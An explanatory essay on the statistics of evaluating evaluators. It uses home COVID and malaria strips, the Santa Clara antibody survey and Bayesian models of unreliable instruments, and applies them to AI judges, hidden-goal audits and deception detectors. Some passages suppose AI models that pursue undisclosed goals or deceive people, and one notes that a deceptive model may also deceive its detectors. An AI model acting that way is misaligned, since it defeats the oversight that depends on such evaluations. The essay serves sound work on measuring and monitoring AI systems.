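# Can One Test Certify Both an Evaluator's Reliability and a Model's Property?

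## What does a test result depend on besides the thing being tested?

A test is a procedure for finding out whether something has a certain property, such as whether a patient carries a virus or whether a piece of software does what its makers intended. The result depends on both the state of the thing being tested and the quality of the test, since a bad test can miss a property that is present or report one that is absent. The person who reads the result often knows neither for certain and has to judge both from the same evidence. Doctors face this problem every day and have established terms for it. AI developers face it when they use one model to grade another, or search a model for goals that it does not disclose.

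A home test for COVID-19 includes a partial check on whether the test itself worked. The user swabs both nostrils, stirs the swab in a liquid that frees viral protein, and lets the liquid soak along an absorbent strip. According to Princeton BioMeditech's instructions for the *Status™ COVID-19 Antigen Rapid Test for Home Use* (2023), the liquid picks up antibodies that carry a gold dye and bind to one protein of the virus. If that protein is present, a band of antibodies further along the strip binds to it, and a coloured test line appears. The rest of the dye travels on to the control line, where different antibodies bind to the dyed antibodies themselves. Two lines mean a positive result, and the control line alone means a negative one. If no control line has formed after 15 minutes, the result is invalid and the user must start again with a new swab and strip.

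The strip's control line shows that the strip ran, meaning that the dye came loose and enough liquid flowed. The test line gives evidence about the sample. Neither line shows whether the strip would have reacted if the virus had been there, which matters a good deal to anyone with a negative result. The control line forms without any virus and does not involve the antibodies at the test line. The two lines have even less in common in Panbio, a strip that Abbott sells in many countries. Patriquin, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *Generation of False-Positive SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Results*, explain that its control line catches a dyed chicken antibody that has no role in detecting the virus. When they removed the chicken antibody, the test line worked as before.

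The control line also doesn't show whether the user swabbed properly. *Current status of the lateral flow immunoassay for the detection of SARS-CoV-2* notes that it does not evaluate sampling technique, so a user who barely touched the nose can still get a negative result with a normal control line. The World Health Organization's *The Use of Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests* (2004), which covers malaria strips of the same general design, says that a valid result needs a control line, but that the line "does not prove that the RDT result is accurate" (RDT stands for rapid diagnostic test). Heat, for example, can make a strip less sensitive. In *Impaired performance of SARS-CoV-2 antigen-detecting rapid diagnostic tests*, Haage, Ferreira de Oliveira-Filho and colleagues (2021) kept 11 brands of COVID-19 strip at 37 °C for three weeks, after which eight of them needed about ten times as much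 virus to react.

### The basic terms

An *evaluator* is whatever turns the state or behaviour of a thing into a verdict. For the home test, the evaluator is the strip together with the person who reads it, because lines can be faint and people read faint lines differently. Bell, Bwanika and colleagues (2017) showed health workers in Laos a malaria strip with a faint positive line, and about one in ten proposed the wrong action (*Prototype Positive Control Wells for Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests*).

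The *property* is what the evaluator's users want it to find or measure, called the target condition in medicine. For the home test, it is infection with the coronavirus. Naming the property takes care because the strip detects a protein, which can remain after an infection ends. The World Health Organization warns that malaria strips may detect protein from dead parasites. It adds that people with high immunity may carry live parasites while their fever has another cause. In such cases, a positive result correctly indicates the protein but not the cause of the illness.

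Measuring how good an evaluator is requires a *reference standard*, an independent source of truth to compare it with. The manufacturer of the Status strip used PCR, a laboratory method that detects the virus's genetic material, and ran both tests on 273 people with symptoms. PCR found the virus in 50 of them, so the *prevalence*, the true share of cases that have the property, was 18%. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the property that the test flags, and the strip flagged 44 of the 50, or 88%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the property that the test clears, and the strip cleared all 223.

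The manufacturer calls these last two figures "percent agreement", which is more careful because PCR can err too. Stanley, Aljewari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Control Strategies in Molecular Diagnostics* that an imperfect reference standard can bias any figures based on it. The reference standard may also detect something slightly different from what the test detects. Aidoo, Patel and Barnwell (2012), in *Dried Plasmodium falciparum-infected samples as positive controls for malaria rapid diagnostic tests*, give the example of checking malaria strips against a microscope. The strip reacts to parasite protein and the microscopist looks for whole parasites, so the two can disagree about a recently treated patient even when neither has made a mistake.

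A figure for a test's sensitivity means little unless the reader knows which infected people it was measured on. The Status instructions report a large American study of three home antigen tests. On the first day of documented infection, a single test caught 34 of 57 people who had symptoms (60%) and 9 of 97 who had none (9%). Virginia Tech's *Diagnostics and Screening*, a textbook chapter, therefore goes too far when it describes sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test.

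Laboratories also use controls, which are cases whose answer the tester already knows. A *positive control* has the property being tested for, so it shows whether the evaluator can detect that property. Bell and colleagues gave health workers in Laos and Uganda small plastic wells containing dried malaria proteins. A worker adds water, puts a little of the solution on a strip from the clinic's own stock, and looks for a test line. The dose is deliberately low, so that a good strip shows a line but one too decayed to be useful does not. Over six months the workers recorded 2,221 positive results with the wells, 10 invalid ones and 166 negative ones. In the 166 negative cases, the control line appeared even though the strip had failed to detect malaria protein.

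The study team followed up the failures by telephone. Each time, a second strip from the same stock reacted, so the team found no bad stock. A worker who transfers too little of the solution can make a good strip look defective. Some workers reasonably wondered whether the wells themselves might be faulty.

A *negative control* lacks the property, so it shows whether the evaluator flags things it should clear. Tap water can serve as one. In 2021 people posted demonstrations on social media of Panbio strips turning positive on it, and Patriquin and colleagues repeated the test with 24 kinds of water. All 24 tested positive when put straight onto the strip, though PCR found no virus in any of them. When used with the kit's buffer solution, as the instructions require, they all tested negative. The likely cause of the false positives is that without the buffer, the dyed antibodies stick to the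 antibodies at the test line with no virus between them.

A case of unknown status cannot serve as a positive or negative control. Supervisors in malaria programmes sometimes watch health workers test their patients and treat this as quality control. Aidoo and colleagues object that it checks only the worker's competence. It can't show whether the test strip works, because nobody knows which result the patient's blood should produce.

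### Consistent and wrong

The word "reliability" is ambiguous here. Virginia Tech uses it to mean consistency, the tendency of an instrument to give the same result on repeated trials, and illustrates it with darts that land in a tight cluster well away from the bull's-eye. In everyday speech, a reliable witness is one whose account turns out to be true. *Evaluator reliability* has this everyday sense and means how far one can trust the evaluator's verdicts to be right. An evaluator can be consistent and still be wrong every time.

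*Investigating the Abbott-Bioline™ malaria antigen Pf/Pv rapid diagnostic test* (Aung, Thu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the Thailand-Myanmar border in which a 20-year-old man came to a clinic with a high fever. An Abbott-Bioline strip was negative for malaria on three consecutive days, while he grew worse and began to lose consciousness. Another brand of strip was then positive, and microscopy showed about 35,000 parasites per microlitre of blood. The researchers then compared the Bioline strip with microscopy in 338 people and found a sensitivity of 0.18 and a specificity of 0.99 for the most dangerous malaria species. Many of those people had few parasites and no symptoms, but even among clinic patients with fever, the strip detected only 9 of 20 infections with that species.

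Repeating a test helps against some errors. The US Food and Drug Administration's *At-Home COVID-19 Diagnostic Tests* advises anyone with a negative home test to take another after 48 hours, because a test may not detect the virus early in an infection. In the American study that the Status instructions report, a single test detected 9 of 97 infected people without symptoms, while two tests taken two days apart detected 35 of 89. The second test helped because the patient's condition had changed in the meantime. If the strips are faulty, a second strip from the same box is likely to have the same fault, so agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the result is correct.

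### Four readings of one result

A test result can be positive or negative, and the test can be working or faulty, which gives four possible cases for the antigen strip.

| | The test works | The test is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The sample very probably contains the virus | The line may have formed without any virus, as with tap water and no buffer |
| Negative | The sample probably contains no virus, or very little | The virus may be there, and the strip too weak to react to it |

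The user can see which row the result belongs to but not which column, and the control line rules out only faults that stop the strip from running.

A faulty test can still give correct results. A strip that never reacted would be right about every healthy person, so in the Status study it would have been right about 223 of the 273 people (82%) without detecting any of the 50 infections. The real strip works, but it missed 6 of those infections. How well a test works is a matter of degree, measured by its sensitivity and specificity.

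Tests of AI models have the same four readings. An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. In an audit for a hidden goal, people or software search for an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When the task is to write a program, a computer often scores it by running the program and checking the output. In the table below, "positive" means that the judge passes the answer, that the auditors report a hidden goal, or that the program passes the checks. Each evaluator also has faults that the table doesn't list.

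| | AI judge grading an answer | Audit for a hidden goal | Benchmark with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, evaluator works | The answer is correct | The model has a hidden goal | The program does its task |
| Positive, evaluator faulty | The answer is wrong, but long and confident enough to pass | The auditors have read a goal into odd but harmless behaviour | The program fails in a situation that no check covers |
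| Negative, evaluator works | The answer is wrong | The model has no hidden goal | The program does not do its task |
| Negative, evaluator faulty | The answer is correct, but in a form the judge does not recognise | The goal exists, and the auditors' methods cannot bring it out | The program is right and one of the checks is wrong |

AI evaluations also have control lines. A log may show that the judge returned a grade for every answer, or that all the checks ran without crashing. This is useful to know, but it provides only the same limited assurance as the strip's control line. For an audit, the equivalent of the malaria wells would be a model in which someone had deliberately planted a hidden goal.

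A benchmark score can be accurate and still lead to a false conclusion, just as a malaria strip can give the correct result for a protein and still lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument and separates the measurement from the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The measurement is 75%. Calling this proficiency in competition algebra is an interpretation. The claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human is much larger, and the same 15 answers support it far less well. It could be false even if every answer was marked correctly. So we need to specify the property before asking whether an evaluator is reliable.

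### A weak question and a strong one

A single result can serve for both the property and the evaluator in a weak sense, because it can be evidence about both. The health workers whom Bell and colleagues interviewed often said that they began to doubt their malaria test strips after too many similar results in a row, especially negative ones. Their doubt was sensible, because a long run of negatives at the height of the malaria season is some evidence that there is less malaria about and some evidence that the strips have gone bad. How strongly it supports each explanation depends on what the worker already knew about the season and the stock of strips.

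One result usually cannot *establish* both a test's reliability and the property it tests for. The young man's third negative strip was what one would expect from either a sound strip and a patient with some other fever, or a bad strip and a patient with severe malaria. The clinic could not tell which from the strip, and the staff found out by using a different brand and a microscope. Testing more patients does not by itself solve the problem, because the share of positive results depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together.

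Outside evidence can fail to settle the matter. Abbott conceded that its strips gave fainter lines than other brands, but said they met specifications and that the users might be at fault. An outside laboratory in Strasbourg found that the strips performed normally, while Aung and colleagues concluded that they were unfit for use.

Auditors who find no hidden goal in a model have some evidence that it has none. Finding nothing doesn't also prove that their audit was thorough, though it is easy to treat it that way. A clinic would make the same mistake if it trusted its test strips because they kept coming up negative, since strips that don't work can also come up negative.

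## Why can one rate of positive results not reveal both the property and the test's accuracy?

Many combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity produce the same rate of positive results. A clinic that knows only this rate therefore cannot calculate any of the three without other information.

### One equation, three unknowns

Write π for the prevalence, Se for the sensitivity and Sp for the specificity. Cases with the property make up a share π of the total, and the test flags a share Se of them. The remaining 1 − π lack the property, and the test wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups gives the rate of positive results, p:

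p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, apply this equation to health insurance records in Quebec, where the "test" for schizophrenia is whether a person's records contain that diagnosis. Earlier studies had treated the share of people with a recorded diagnosis as the prevalence. That is correct if the records include every case and no false diagnoses, but nobody had checked whether they do. These yes/no records provide only one independent number, p, while the equation has three unknowns.

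Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Here none of the three unknowns is identified.

Suppose an evaluator reads transcripts of a model's conversations and flags 20% of them as deceptive. At least three very different situations fit.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
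| 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If an evaluator flags 20% of a model's transcripts as deceptive, several explanations fit. If the evaluator is perfect, one transcript in five is deceptive. If it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, which many people would consider respectable, the model may never deceive anyone. If it has a sensitivity of 0.4 and no false alarms, half the transcripts are deceptive and the evaluator misses most of them. Another million transcripts would not distinguish these situations, because the rate would get closer to 20% in all three.

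The rate of positive results still limits the possible values of sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 − Sp), because it is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. If the rate is 20% and the evaluator is at least as likely to flag a deceptive transcript as an honest one, its false-positive rate is at most 20% and its sensitivity is at least 20%.

This limit becomes useful when the rate is very low. Slovakia tested about 3.6 million people, two-thirds of its population, with an antigen strip. In the county of Rožňava, the rate of positive results was at most 0.40%, allowing for chance, and *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* infers that the strip's specificity was above 99.6%. The low rate is not evidence of good sensitivity, because a strip that never reacted would have produced an even lower rate.

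### Solving for the prevalence

If someone has measured the sensitivity and specificity on a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known answers, only the prevalence remains unknown. Rearranging the equation gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it can also correct the pass rate an AI judge reports. If the evaluator that flags 20% of transcripts has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the estimated prevalence is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

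The denominator is *Youden's J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals the difference between how often the test flags cases with the property and how often it flags cases without it. As the prevalence goes from 0 to 100%, the rate of positive results goes from the false-positive rate to the sensitivity, a change of J. When J is small, all possible prevalences fall within a narrow range of positive rates, so a small error in the observed rate becomes a large error in the estimated prevalence.

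Suppose the evaluator flagged 80 of 400 transcripts, a rate of 20%. Chance alone gives that rate a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 2 percentage points. The correction divides that standard error by J.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Estimated prevalence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 17% | 2 points |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20% | 4 points |
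| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | undefined (0/0) | undefined |

If an evaluator with a J of zero flags 20% of deceptive transcripts, it also flags 20% of the others. It would report 20% at any prevalence, so the prevalence cannot be calculated from its reports.

A low J also magnifies mistakes about the test's accuracy. If the evaluator with a J of 0.10 has a specificity of 0.80 rather than the assumed 0.85, the estimate drops from 50% to zero. The same mistake about the evaluator with a J of 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 17% to 12%.

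The formula can also give impossible answers. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, point out that the estimated prevalence is negative whenever the observed rate of positives is below the assumed false-positive rate. A negative estimate is still a useful warning that either chance kept the number of positives low or the assumed false-positive rate is wrong for these cases.

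### Fifty positives in Santa Clara

A survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much can depend on a test's specificity. In April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County for antibodies, which can reveal a past infection (*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, 2020). They recruited people through Facebook advertisements, took blood at drive-through sites and used a test strip of the same general kind as the home antigen test. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive.

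The researchers weighted the sample to match the county by sex, race and postal area, which raised the rate to 2.8%. After correcting for the test's errors under three sets of assumptions, they estimated a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%, or 48,000 to 81,000 infections, which was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. These estimates implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from other outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

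The evidence on specificity came from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic. The strip wrongly flagged two of them, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Two errors are very few to base a rate on, and the reported 95% confidence interval for the specificity ran from 98.3% to 99.9%. The table below shows the corrected results of the unweighted survey for specificities within that interval, assuming a sensitivity of 0.80.

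| Specificity | Expected false positives if nobody was infected | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | below zero |

Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, pointed out in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020) that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would account for every positive result in the survey. He said the true prevalence was obviously not zero, but "the data are consistent with zero."

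Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would bring their weighted estimate of 2.8% down to less than 1%. Their published intervals were nevertheless well above zero, partly because of an error. Jeffrey Spence, a geneticist at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that they appeared to have divided the variance by the number of people in the study, which does not belong in the calculation and makes the intervals too narrow. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed.

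Gelman and Carpenter redid the analysis with all three quantities unknown. They combined the 50 positives among 3,330 residents with the strip's results on known samples, which were correct for 399 of 401 negatives and 103 of 122 positives. Their Bayesian analysis started by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then used the counts to calculate how plausible each combination of values was. The 95% interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

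The Stanford team collected more evidence on specificity, bringing the number of known negative samples to 3,324, according to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020). Their revised interval for prevalence was 0.7% to 1.8%, which excludes zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), a separate reanalysis, reaches a similar result only by assuming that the true false-positive rate was close to the measured 0.5%.

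But the 3,324 samples came from 13 studies with different false positive rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists one study with no false positives among 1,102 samples and another with four among 150. Pooling the samples assumes that specificity was the same in every study and at the drive-through sites in Santa Clara. When Gelman and Carpenter let sensitivity and specificity vary between studies, the interval for the prevalence widened to between 0 and 16%.

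Only 1.5% of people tested positive, yet Gelman and Carpenter could not at first rule out a prevalence of 16%. Only three studies had measured the strip's sensitivity, too few to exclude the possibility that it missed more than nine infections in ten in this survey. When they added the assumption that accuracy varies only modestly from study to study, the interval shrank to between 0.1% and 2.1%. They admit that the answer depends on this assumption, but reply that the Stanford team also made an assumption by pooling the studies, which treats accuracy as not varying at all.

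The published version of the survey, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), estimates the prevalence at 1.2% before weighting and 2.8% after. It still concludes that infection was probably much more widespread than the case count suggested, and this may well be right. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the survey could not establish this, because the same data fitted both the original claims and an infection rate near zero.

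Gelman and Vehtari also checked which data informed each estimate by varying the influence of the survey and of the known samples in turn. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity depended on the known samples and hardly at all on the survey. So the researchers learned almost nothing about the strip's accuracy from testing 3,330 residents.

The difficulty is worst when the property is rare. If 20% of the residents had tested positive, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would have implied a prevalence of 24.5%, and a rate of 1.5% would have implied 23.6%, a difference too small to matter much. Hidden goals and deliberate deception may be rare in AI models too, in which case an auditor would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely.

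### Ten questions and one grader

The problem appears even in a test short enough to count by hand, and it does not come from random sampling. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) considers a grader who labels ten items "a" or "b" when nobody has the answer key. A complete scorecard would contain three numbers: how many items are truly "a", how many of those the grader got right, and how many of the true "b" items the grader got right. Before anyone sees the grader's answers, 286 scorecards are possible.

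Now suppose the grader answered "a" four times and "b" six times. At most four "a" answers and six "b" answers can be correct, which leaves 210 scorecards. The numbers on a scorecard must also add up. For example, a scorecard with seven true "a" items, three correct "a" answers and one correct "b" answer is impossible. If only one of the six "b" answers was correct, the other five items were really "a". Adding the three correct "a" answers gives eight true "a" items, not seven.

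Removing all such contradictions leaves 35 scorecards. Anywhere from none to four of the "a" answers may be correct, and anywhere from none to six of the "b" answers, which gives five times seven combinations. Each pair of counts determines how many items were truly "a".

The count rules out 251 of 286 scorecards, but the remaining ones include every possible number of true "a" items from zero to ten and every possible grader score from zero to ten. The count does link the two. If we learn from another source that none of the items was truly "a", the grader must have scored exactly six. If we learn that four were, the score could be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so even someone who knows the exact prevalence may learn little about the grader.

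A longer test does not help. If the grader labels 200 of 1,000 items "a", the same reasoning eliminates 99.9% of the scorecards, but the true number of "a" items can still be anything from zero to 1,000.

### Why more AI reports do not help

Gathering more opinions on each item cannot identify the prevalence without some outside restriction, whether the opinions come from asking one AI model the same question in ten ways or from asking ten models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this.

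Suppose a developer wants to know the share π of a chatbot's replies that are toxic and asks three models whether each one is toxic. Each reply then has a pattern of three yes/no answers, and the developer can observe how common each pattern is. The observed distribution is a mixture of the pattern distributions for toxic and harmless replies, with weights π and 1 − π. This is the prevalence equation with a pattern of answers in place of a single flag.

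Suppose the toxic replies and the harmless replies both have the distribution that the developer observed. Mixing two identical distributions in any proportion gives the same distribution, so every prevalence from 0 to 1 fits the data. In this scenario, the three models together are like the evaluator with a J of zero. The same argument holds with a fourth model or a tenth wording, which would only make the patterns longer.

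Even if the models largely agree, they could all be reacting to something other than toxicity, such as swearing. Chen and colleagues note that language models share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data, so their errors may well coincide. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) explains that some designs with several tests, such as three tests in one population, identify the prevalence. But these designs depend on assumptions about how the tests' errors are related.

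More replies do not help either. Suppose a statistical method must report a range that contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, however good or bad the models are. It must do this even when the models' answers have nothing to do with toxicity. In that case the data look the same whether the prevalence is 5% or 95%, so the range must include each possible value at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that if the range is always an unbroken interval, it must run from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time, regardless of the number of replies.

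Assuming that toxic replies are flagged at least as often as harmless ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal. Assuming that toxic replies are flagged strictly more often barely helps, because the difference could be arbitrarily small.

Chen and colleagues say that they are applying known results about mixtures to AI labels, not introducing new mathematics. It is fair to assume that a leading model's toxicity labels are related to toxicity, but that assumption is based on experience with cases whose answers people knew, and the unlabelled replies add no support for it. Narrowing the range also requires an assumption about how good the labels are.

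### What outside calibration buys

A guaranteed minimum for each kind of accuracy is enough to get started. Suppose a calibration set shows that an evaluator's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. Cases with the property then produce flags amounting to at least *a*π of the total. This cannot exceed the observed rate p, so π is at most p/*a*. For the lower limit, assume that the evaluator flags every case with the property and as many of the others as *b* allows. Even then p is at most π + (1 − *b*)(1 − π), and rearranging gives

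(p + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ π ≤ p/*a*

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits.

If an evaluator flags 20% of transcripts, and its sensitivity is guaranteed to be at least 0.4 and its specificity at least 0.8, the prevalence is between 0 and 50%. The two extreme situations in the first table match these limits. Raising the guaranteed minimums to 0.8 and 0.9 narrows the range to between 11% and 25%, without any additional transcripts.

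Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 chatbot replies that experts had also judged, using the experts' labels to set the true share of toxic replies at 65.0%. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, flagged 56.2% of the replies. Given its sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.871, the method estimated the true share at between 49.7% and 70.7%. Claude-2, an older Anthropic model, caught only about a third of the toxic replies, and its range was much wider, from 15.6% to 78.9%.

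If the two accuracy figures for GPT-4 are exact rather than minimums, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 65.0%, which is exactly right. This is to be expected, because the figures come from the same 1,000 replies. For a new batch of replies, GPT-4's accuracy would be known only approximately. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate the range using cautious lower limits of 0.755 for sensitivity and 0.823 for specificity, which widens it to 46.8–74.4%. They recommend measuring accuracy on different cases from those used to estimate prevalence.

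The same data set includes another 28,194 replies, for which it records only how many of three models flagged each one. Applying the models' average accuracy from the 1,000 judged replies, Chen and colleagues can conclude only that between 55.4% and 100% of the larger set is toxic. With only the flag counts for the 1,000 replies, they get a range of 34.8% to 73.1%, so having 28 times as many replies did not narrow the range.

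## What does a single positive or null result say about the instrument?

A single result can change what a clinic's staff believe about both the patient and the test strip, and the staff can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. They list every way the result could have come about, assign each the probability it had before the test, and divide each probability by the total.

### A flag from a detector that may not work

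Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, apply the rule to a simple kind of doubtful instrument. It is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or useless and, like a randomiser, gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. The user doesn't know which kind it is and starts with a probability *h* that the hypothesis is true and a probability *r* that the instrument is reliable. Bovens and Hartmann also assume that, before the report arrives, learning whether the instrument is reliable would not change the user's opinion of the hypothesis, or vice versa.

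A positive report can come about in two ways. The instrument may be reliable and the hypothesis true, which has probability *hr*. Or the instrument may be useless and have come up positive by chance, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). After a positive report, the probability that the instrument is reliable is the first of these as a share of both:

new trust = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

This is larger than *r* only if *h* is larger than the denominator. The denominator is a weighted average of *h* and *a*, with weights *r* and 1 − *r*, so *h* exceeds it exactly when *h* is greater than *a*. A positive report therefore raises trust in the instrument only if the hypothesis was already more probable than *a*. A reliable instrument gives a positive report with probability *h* and a useless one with probability *a*, so the report is evidence for whichever kind was more likely to produce it.

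Suppose a developer has a new deception detector and gives it even odds of working. If it doesn't work, it flags 30% of transcripts at random, so *a* is 0.3. The detector now flags one transcript. In the first case, the transcript comes from a model that the developer has often caught lying, and the prior probability of deception is 0.6. In the second, it comes from a model with a good record, and the prior is 0.05. The table shows 2,000 imagined repetitions of each case, with a working detector in half of them.

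| | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from a working detector | 600 | 50 |
| Random flags on deceptive transcripts | 180 | 15 |
| Random flags on honest transcripts | 120 | 285 |
| All flags | 900 | 350 |
| Probability of deception after a flag | 780/900 = 0.87 | 65/350 = 0.19 |
| Probability that the detector works | 600/900 = 0.67 | 50/350 = 0.14 |

In the first case, the flag supports both the hypothesis and the detector. In the second, the flag makes deception almost four times as probable but lowers trust in the detector from 0.5 to 0.14. The developer should therefore take the transcript more seriously and trust the detector much less.

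These two changes are compatible because a useless detector is uninformative rather than misleading. If the detector works, the transcript is certainly deceptive. If it doesn't, the probability of deception stays at 0.05. The new probability weights these two cases by their probabilities, so it is 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 0.19. In this model, a positive report always makes the hypothesis more probable, however much it lowers confidence in the instrument.

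The detector's report also links two questions that were separate before, whether the detector works and whether the transcript is deceptive, so evidence about one is now evidence about the other. If the flagged transcript in the second case is later proved honest, the detector must be useless, because a working detector never flags an honest transcript. If the transcript turns out to be deceptive, the probability that the detector works rises from 0.14 to 50/65, or about 0.77. This further evidence has to come from somewhere other than the flag.

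The absence of a flag has the opposite effect on trust. With a prior of 0.6, it would have lowered trust from 0.5 to 0.36, because a working detector would probably have flagged the transcript. In the other case, it would have raised trust to 0.58. Before the test is run, the possible rises and falls in trust always cancel out on average. With a prior of 0.6, there is a 45% chance of a flag, which raises trust to 0.67, and a 55% chance of no flag, which lowers it to 0.36, so the weighted average is still 0.5. A developer therefore can't expect to make a detector more credible by running it on one more transcript.

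The same formula applies to controls. A positive control is a case with an *h* of 1, and a flag on one raises trust in the detector from 0.5 to 0.77. Trust doesn't rise further because the random detector would also have flagged the control three times in ten. If the detector misses the control, the developer knows the detector is useless. Neither result on an ordinary transcript could have established that.

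Bovens and Hartmann's full model adds a step because scientists usually test a consequence of a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. The consequence is more probable if the hypothesis is true, but either can be true without the other. A positive report then raises trust in the instrument only if the prior probability of the *consequence* was greater than *a*. In their first numerical example, *h*, *r* and *a* are all 1/2, and the consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8 but leaves trust in the instrument unchanged, because the consequence was exactly as probable as a random positive.

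The assumption that the hypothesis and the instrument's reliability are unrelated can fail. An instrument often depends on a theory of how it works, and that theory may belong to the same body of ideas as the hypothesis. Bovens and Hartmann give an example with an *h* of 0.1, an *a* of 0.5 and an initial trust of 0.26. If the theory behind the instrument is unrelated to the hypothesis, a positive report cuts trust to about 0.07 and raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.16. If the theory is much more likely to be true when the hypothesis is, trust falls only to between 0.17 and 0.18, and the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.20. We cannot tell from the report which case applies. With AI models, the instrument could also be less reliable when the hypothesis is true, since a model that deceives people may be good at deceiving detectors.

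### Instruments that err in one direction

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that a faulty source of scientific evidence usually errs in the same direction each time rather than at random. Researchers may search their data until they find the answer they want, or falsify results to please a sponsor. A drug may be harmless in mice because mice lack a biological mechanism that humans have, in which case every test in mice will wrongly suggest that the drug is safe for humans.

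Claveau's main example is the OPERA experiment, whose researchers announced in 2011 that they had measured subatomic particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Other physicists suspected a hidden systematic error, and the OPERA team eventually found faults in its equipment. Claveau argues that if the team had rerun the experiment with the same set-up and got the same answer, most physicists would have been unimpressed. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, agreement between repeated runs is evidence that the instrument is not a randomiser, which matters when trying to establish an instrument's reliability from its own results.

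Claveau replaces the randomiser with a source that, if faulty, always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one, regardless of the truth. The user doesn't know which, and *a* becomes the user's degree of belief that a faulty source is stuck on positive. For a single report the numbers stay the same, because a positive report from a faulty source still has probability *a*. But the user should now choose *a* by considering which report a broken instrument is likely to be stuck on, rather than how often it comes up positive. People who know the instrument often have good reason to expect one over the other.

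Made-up numbers can illustrate the physicists' reaction to OPERA. Suppose they gave faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of one in 1,000, thought the experiment was 90% likely to be reliable, and thought a faulty set-up had a 30% chance of producing this result. After the announcement, the probability that the experiment was reliable falls to 3%, and the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos rises thirtyfold, also to 3%. The physicists would therefore have had good reason to look for a fault while keeping the claim in mind.

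If a faulty detector flags everything, *a* is 1, which is higher than the prior of any uncertain hypothesis. Every flag then lowers trust in the detector, from 0.5 to 0.38 with a prior of 0.6 and to 0.05 with a prior of 0.05. If a faulty detector never flags anything, *a* is 0, and a single flag proves both that the detector works and that the transcript is deceptive. One result settles both questions in this case only because the user already knew that a faulty detector never flags anything and that a working one makes no mistakes.

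When *a* is zero, negative results cause the trouble. A malaria strip ruined by heat behaves roughly like this. Suppose a health worker thinks a strip is equally likely to be dead or working, and it comes up negative. If the patient had a 60% chance of malaria before the test, the chance that the strip works falls to 29%, and the chance of malaria is still 43%. If the patient had a 5% chance, the chance that the strip works barely changes, falling to 49%. A negative result can never raise trust in such a strip, because a dead strip always gives one and a working strip gives one only some of the time.

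Claveau's stuck source and the randomiser both represent a faulty source as one whose reports carry no information. Claveau points out that this is wrong for a miscalibrated instrument. If a clock is behind by a known amount, adding the difference gives the true time. Early critics of OPERA suspected a fault of this sort in how the experiment's clocks were synchronised.

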